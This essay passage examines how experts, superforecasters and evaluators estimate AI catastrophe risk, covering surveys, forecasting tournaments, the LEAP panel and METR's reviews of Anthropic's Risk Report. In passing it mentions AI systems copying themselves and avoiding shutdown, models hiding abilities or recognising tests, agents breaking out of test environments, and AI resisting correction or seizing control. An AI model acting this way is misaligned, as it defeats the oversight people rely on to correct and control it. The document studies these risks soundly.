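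A few safety specialists may be responsible for much of the gap. About 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well, and about four of them thought AI can always be turned off. If ten of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those ten agreed, then four of the other 15 did, or 27%. Excluding the safety researchers would then roughly halve the gap with the 41% figure.

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry or worried people read more about it. The same goes for the higher estimates from ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the subject.

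Field ran a small experiment that could in principle separate the two explanations. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random, and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is weak evidence about the effect of months of study.

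People can understand the problem without knowing the vocabulary. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some had apparently met the idea under another name or worked it out themselves. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts than the others, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue that worry comes from knowing too little about how the systems work.

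A convincing test would randomly assign a few hundred researchers to either a serious AI safety course that includes sceptical readings or a course on another subject, then ask for their estimates of AI risk a year later.

### Months of paid argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, which should have given participants enough time to consider the evidence. Of the 169 people who took part, about half were superforecasters and half were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that helped other people forecast better. Participants first worked alone, then in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally they read the reasoning of another team. Nobody can score a forecast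 about 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for those questions the institute rewarded people for predicting one another's estimates.

These are the median estimates from the institute's 2023 report. In the rows about AI, the experts are AI specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
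| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people were left. People sometimes mistake the experts' 6% for their estimate for AI, which was 3%. That 3% isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's 5%, because ESPAI's questions also count permanent disempowerment.

The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would produce a shared estimate, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups didn't converge. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, and at the end the AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

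One possible reason is that the participants had too many topics to cover, since they also forecast nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a second project, only about AI, in April and May 2023. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how the institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned people. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and met on video calls. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

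Both groups also looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring their views closer together. The best candidate was whether an evaluation group such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. By the participants' estimates, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

Both sides may care about evidence and still not change their minds, because people shouldn't change their minds when they hear an argument they already know. After eight weeks, the two sides understood each other's arguments fairly well. Each side could still have learned from the other's estimate. If a well-informed person looks at the same facts and arrives at 20% instead of 0.1%, that is a reason to question 0.1%. Someone can reasonably ignore it only if they think the other person's judgement is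 worse. The sceptics could suspect that people who worry about AI choose to specialise in it. The concerned group could reply that skill at forecasting elections doesn't help with an event that has no precedent.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that within the next 1,000 years AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the concerned gave 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive later and take longer to change the world, which would give people more chances to intervene. So the pace of AI progress since 2023 is relevant to the dispute, though it can't settle it.

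### Dates that moved and a median that didn't

Between the 2022 and 2023 ESPAI surveys, the date by which respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier, while the median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

On an unflattering reading, the 5% reflects a vague unease unconnected to what researchers believe about the technology. Learning that HLMI may come much sooner should have changed a meaningful estimate, but the 5% stayed the same.

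But the news needn't change the answer by much. Suppose a researcher thinks that the danger starts when HLMI arrives and is equally large in every year after that. For the century from 2023 to 2123, HLMI in 2060 leaves 63 dangerous years, and HLMI in 2047 leaves 76. An estimate of 5% should then rise to

$$1 - 0.95^{76/63} \approx 6\%$$

Someone who thinks preparation matters should change their estimate more. If each year of preparation removes 3% of the remaining risk, losing 13 years would raise the risk by about half, from 5% to about 7.4%, though a respondent who rounds might still answer 5%. The survey's general extinction question sets no time limit, so a researcher who believes the danger depends only on whether people can control HLMI has no reason to change their answer to it.

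Good news may also have offset some of the bad news. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys and mostly did what people asked, and governments had begun to discuss AI safety. There is no direct evidence that respondents reasoned this way.

The two surveys also reached different people, so they can't show whether any individual's estimate changed. ESPAI's public data do allow a simpler check, which is to compare the risk estimates of respondents who expect HLMI by 2035 with those of respondents who expect it in 2100. If the estimates are the same, researchers don't treat speed as important to the danger, and a flat median over time is unsurprising. If respondents who expect HLMI earlier give higher estimates, the flat median is harder to explain.

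For now it seems most likely that researchers change their views readily about capabilities but slowly about catastrophe. They get almost no feedback on whether humanity will survive, but constant feedback on capabilities, because every new model comes with test scores.

### Who predicted AI progress best

The Forecasting Research Institute has followed the same group of forecasters since June 2025, which avoids comparing different people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) started with 339 experts, including computer scientists, company staff, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters as people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well in a later public competition.

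One of the panel's first questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. According to the institute's corrected description, the question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had occurred. In the rapid scenario, AI outdoes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose this scenario, which is not the same as giving it a 23% chance of happening.

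The 23% is therefore the average forecast of how much of the panel would vote for rapid progress. An expert who felt certain of moderate progress but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid would have answered 25%, while giving rapid progress no chance. Other experts may have expected a vote share close to their own probability of rapid progress, but we can't tell from the average.

The panel also made forecasts that can already be checked. The table gives some that Todd scored in October 2026, along with one from the latest ESPAI. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are difficult tests of mathematics and programming. An AI system's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

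| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
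| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median ESPAI respondent, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of 2027.

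The persuasion tournament had shown the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the tournament's forecasts of three benchmark scores and of whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. AI experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 25%, and superforecasters 10%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

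The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease that had resolved by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well over the whole set, so superforecasters seem to have had a particular problem with AI. Habits that usually help forecasters, such as assuming that things will change slowly, work badly when a trend is exponential.

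A few people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues, described AI systems that automate AI research, become superintelligent within about a year and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd also found the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic, as advances they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18.

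These results deserve some caution. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss, and he graded his own along with everyone else's. The misses also aren't independent, since most of them reflect the fact that progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast. Being wrong on six questions may therefore amount to a single mistake.

Forecasters have at least responded to the evidence. The institute asked LEAP's members again about AI's effects between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and both experts and superforecasters expected more impact than they had nine months earlier, according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. The survey took place before the summer's hacking incident and the autumn's results in mathematics.

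### Why accuracy about capabilities doesn't carry over to catastrophe

A catastrophe requires several things to happen, and the forecasts so far have been tested on only one of them. So even if Kokotajlo and other worried people have forecast AI better than the sceptics, that doesn't show they are probably right about the danger.

Suppose two forecasters both give a 90% chance that extremely capable AI will exist by 2060, and that this estimate is well judged, but they disagree about the rest. All the numbers in this example are invented.

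| Step | Worried forecaster | Unworried forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely capable AI exists by 2060 | 90% | 90% |
| If so, people lose control of it | 50% | 1% |
| If so, humanity never recovers | 40% | 10% |
| All three | 18% | 0.09% |

Their estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of 200, and their excellent record on the first row is no reason to prefer either estimate. In the persuasion tournament, the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and their estimates of long-run risk.

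Predicting what AI can do is also a different skill from predicting its effects. In March 2025, Todd wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Most forecasters agreed, and by October 2026 AI had had no large effect on GDP or employment. The same people who had badly underestimated AI's ability at mathematics were right about its economic impact. A sceptic could take this as a sign that society absorbs new technology slowly, however well it performs on tests. People who are worried can answer that a system able to seize control wouldn't have to wait for companies to adopt it.

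The record is still relevant to people who think the risk is low because they expect slow progress. That reason is now much weaker. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, and only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed. Anyone whose 0.38% estimate depended on dates like these should now give a higher one. Someone who thinks that containment will hold, or that capable systems will do as they are told, doesn't have this reason to change their estimate.

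Events probably won't show which estimates of extinction risk are accurate. A forecaster who gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and one who gives it 0.1% both expect to be alive in 2030, so being alive then wouldn't prove either of them wrong. Warning signs, such as an AI system that resists correction outside a test, would be more informative. Forecasters could commit in advance to how much each sign would change their estimates.

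### An assessment that starts from the evidence

Evaluators can assess risk by examining particular AI systems instead of asking people for a number. Anthropic did this for its own models in its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026. A large part of the report concerns *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Among other claims, the report argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes.

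Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low". The security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous report had rated it "very low". Anthropic had therefore at least become more worried as its models improved.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). On 20 October, the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe in July had probably been low, but they mainly credited the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the full report that Anthropic left out of the public version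 also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

Their reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Reassurance based on limited capabilities fades as each new model becomes more capable than the last, whereas good safeguards might have reassured them for longer. A survey answer of 5% doesn't include a reason, so nobody can tell what would change the respondent's answer.

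A reader can also dispute the argument one claim at a time. Someone who thinks that models hide their abilities, for example, can dispute just the claim that they don't. But this works only where the evidence is public, and most of it isn't. Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal report and had no independent access to its models or staff. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing and they kept their conclusions.

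METR got far more access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations, so METR still had to rely on judgement despite having more data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

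A similar split arose in May over an earlier Anthropic report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of public reports of the model automating a whole field.

These reviews cover one company's models over a few months, while survey respondents were mostly thinking about systems that don't exist yet. The reviews therefore don't contradict researchers who put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. They also give no number for "low", so nobody will be able to check later whether it was accurate.

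### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on its effects

Most of the people whose warnings and reassurances about AI make news are famous for building it, which may not qualify them to predict what it will do to the world.

There is a reasonable case that concern follows the evidence. People who train models see failures that never reach the public, and they know which safeguards are solid and which are improvised. They are also better at predicting what comes next, at least in AI, where the tournament's experts did better than superforecasters on every result above. If a catastrophe would come from a technical failure, the people who understand the technology should be the first to notice the danger.

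In 1942, for example, Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists designing the bomb were the right people to ask, because the answer depended on nuclear reactions, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. But Bethe had no special method for predicting whether governments would use the bombs or how many countries would build them, because those were not questions in physics.

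Inventors can also be wrong about their own field. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day or so Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell likes this story because it shows an expert being too sceptical, but it is equally a reason not to trust experts who are alarmed.

Geoffrey Hinton made a mistake in the other direction in 2016, when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Radiologists are still in demand, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall, reports that Hinton admits he was wrong about jobs. AI did become very good at reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors and take responsibility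 for decisions. Hinton's knowledge of neural networks didn't help him see how much that would matter.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, argues that most AI researchers specialise in one branch of the field and are not automatically experts in AI safety, just as software developers are not automatically experts in cybersecurity. Yampolskiy, who is among the most pessimistic people in the debate, uses this point against sceptics, but it applies equally to worried researchers who have never studied AI safety.

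There may be no real experts on the probability of extinction, even among safety researchers, who are the obvious alternative because they have at least studied how AI could escape control. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that expert judgement becomes reliable only where the world is regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right. Firefighters and chess players work under these conditions, but neither condition holds for estimating the chance of human extinction, even for people who have trained many AI models.

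This is a good reason to distrust anybody's overall estimate, including a very low one, but what builders know still matters for the parts of the problem that do give feedback. An engineer who has watched agents break out of three test environments has learned something about how well a fourth would hold them. Someone who has worked in government is better placed to judge whether a government would shut the agents down in time.
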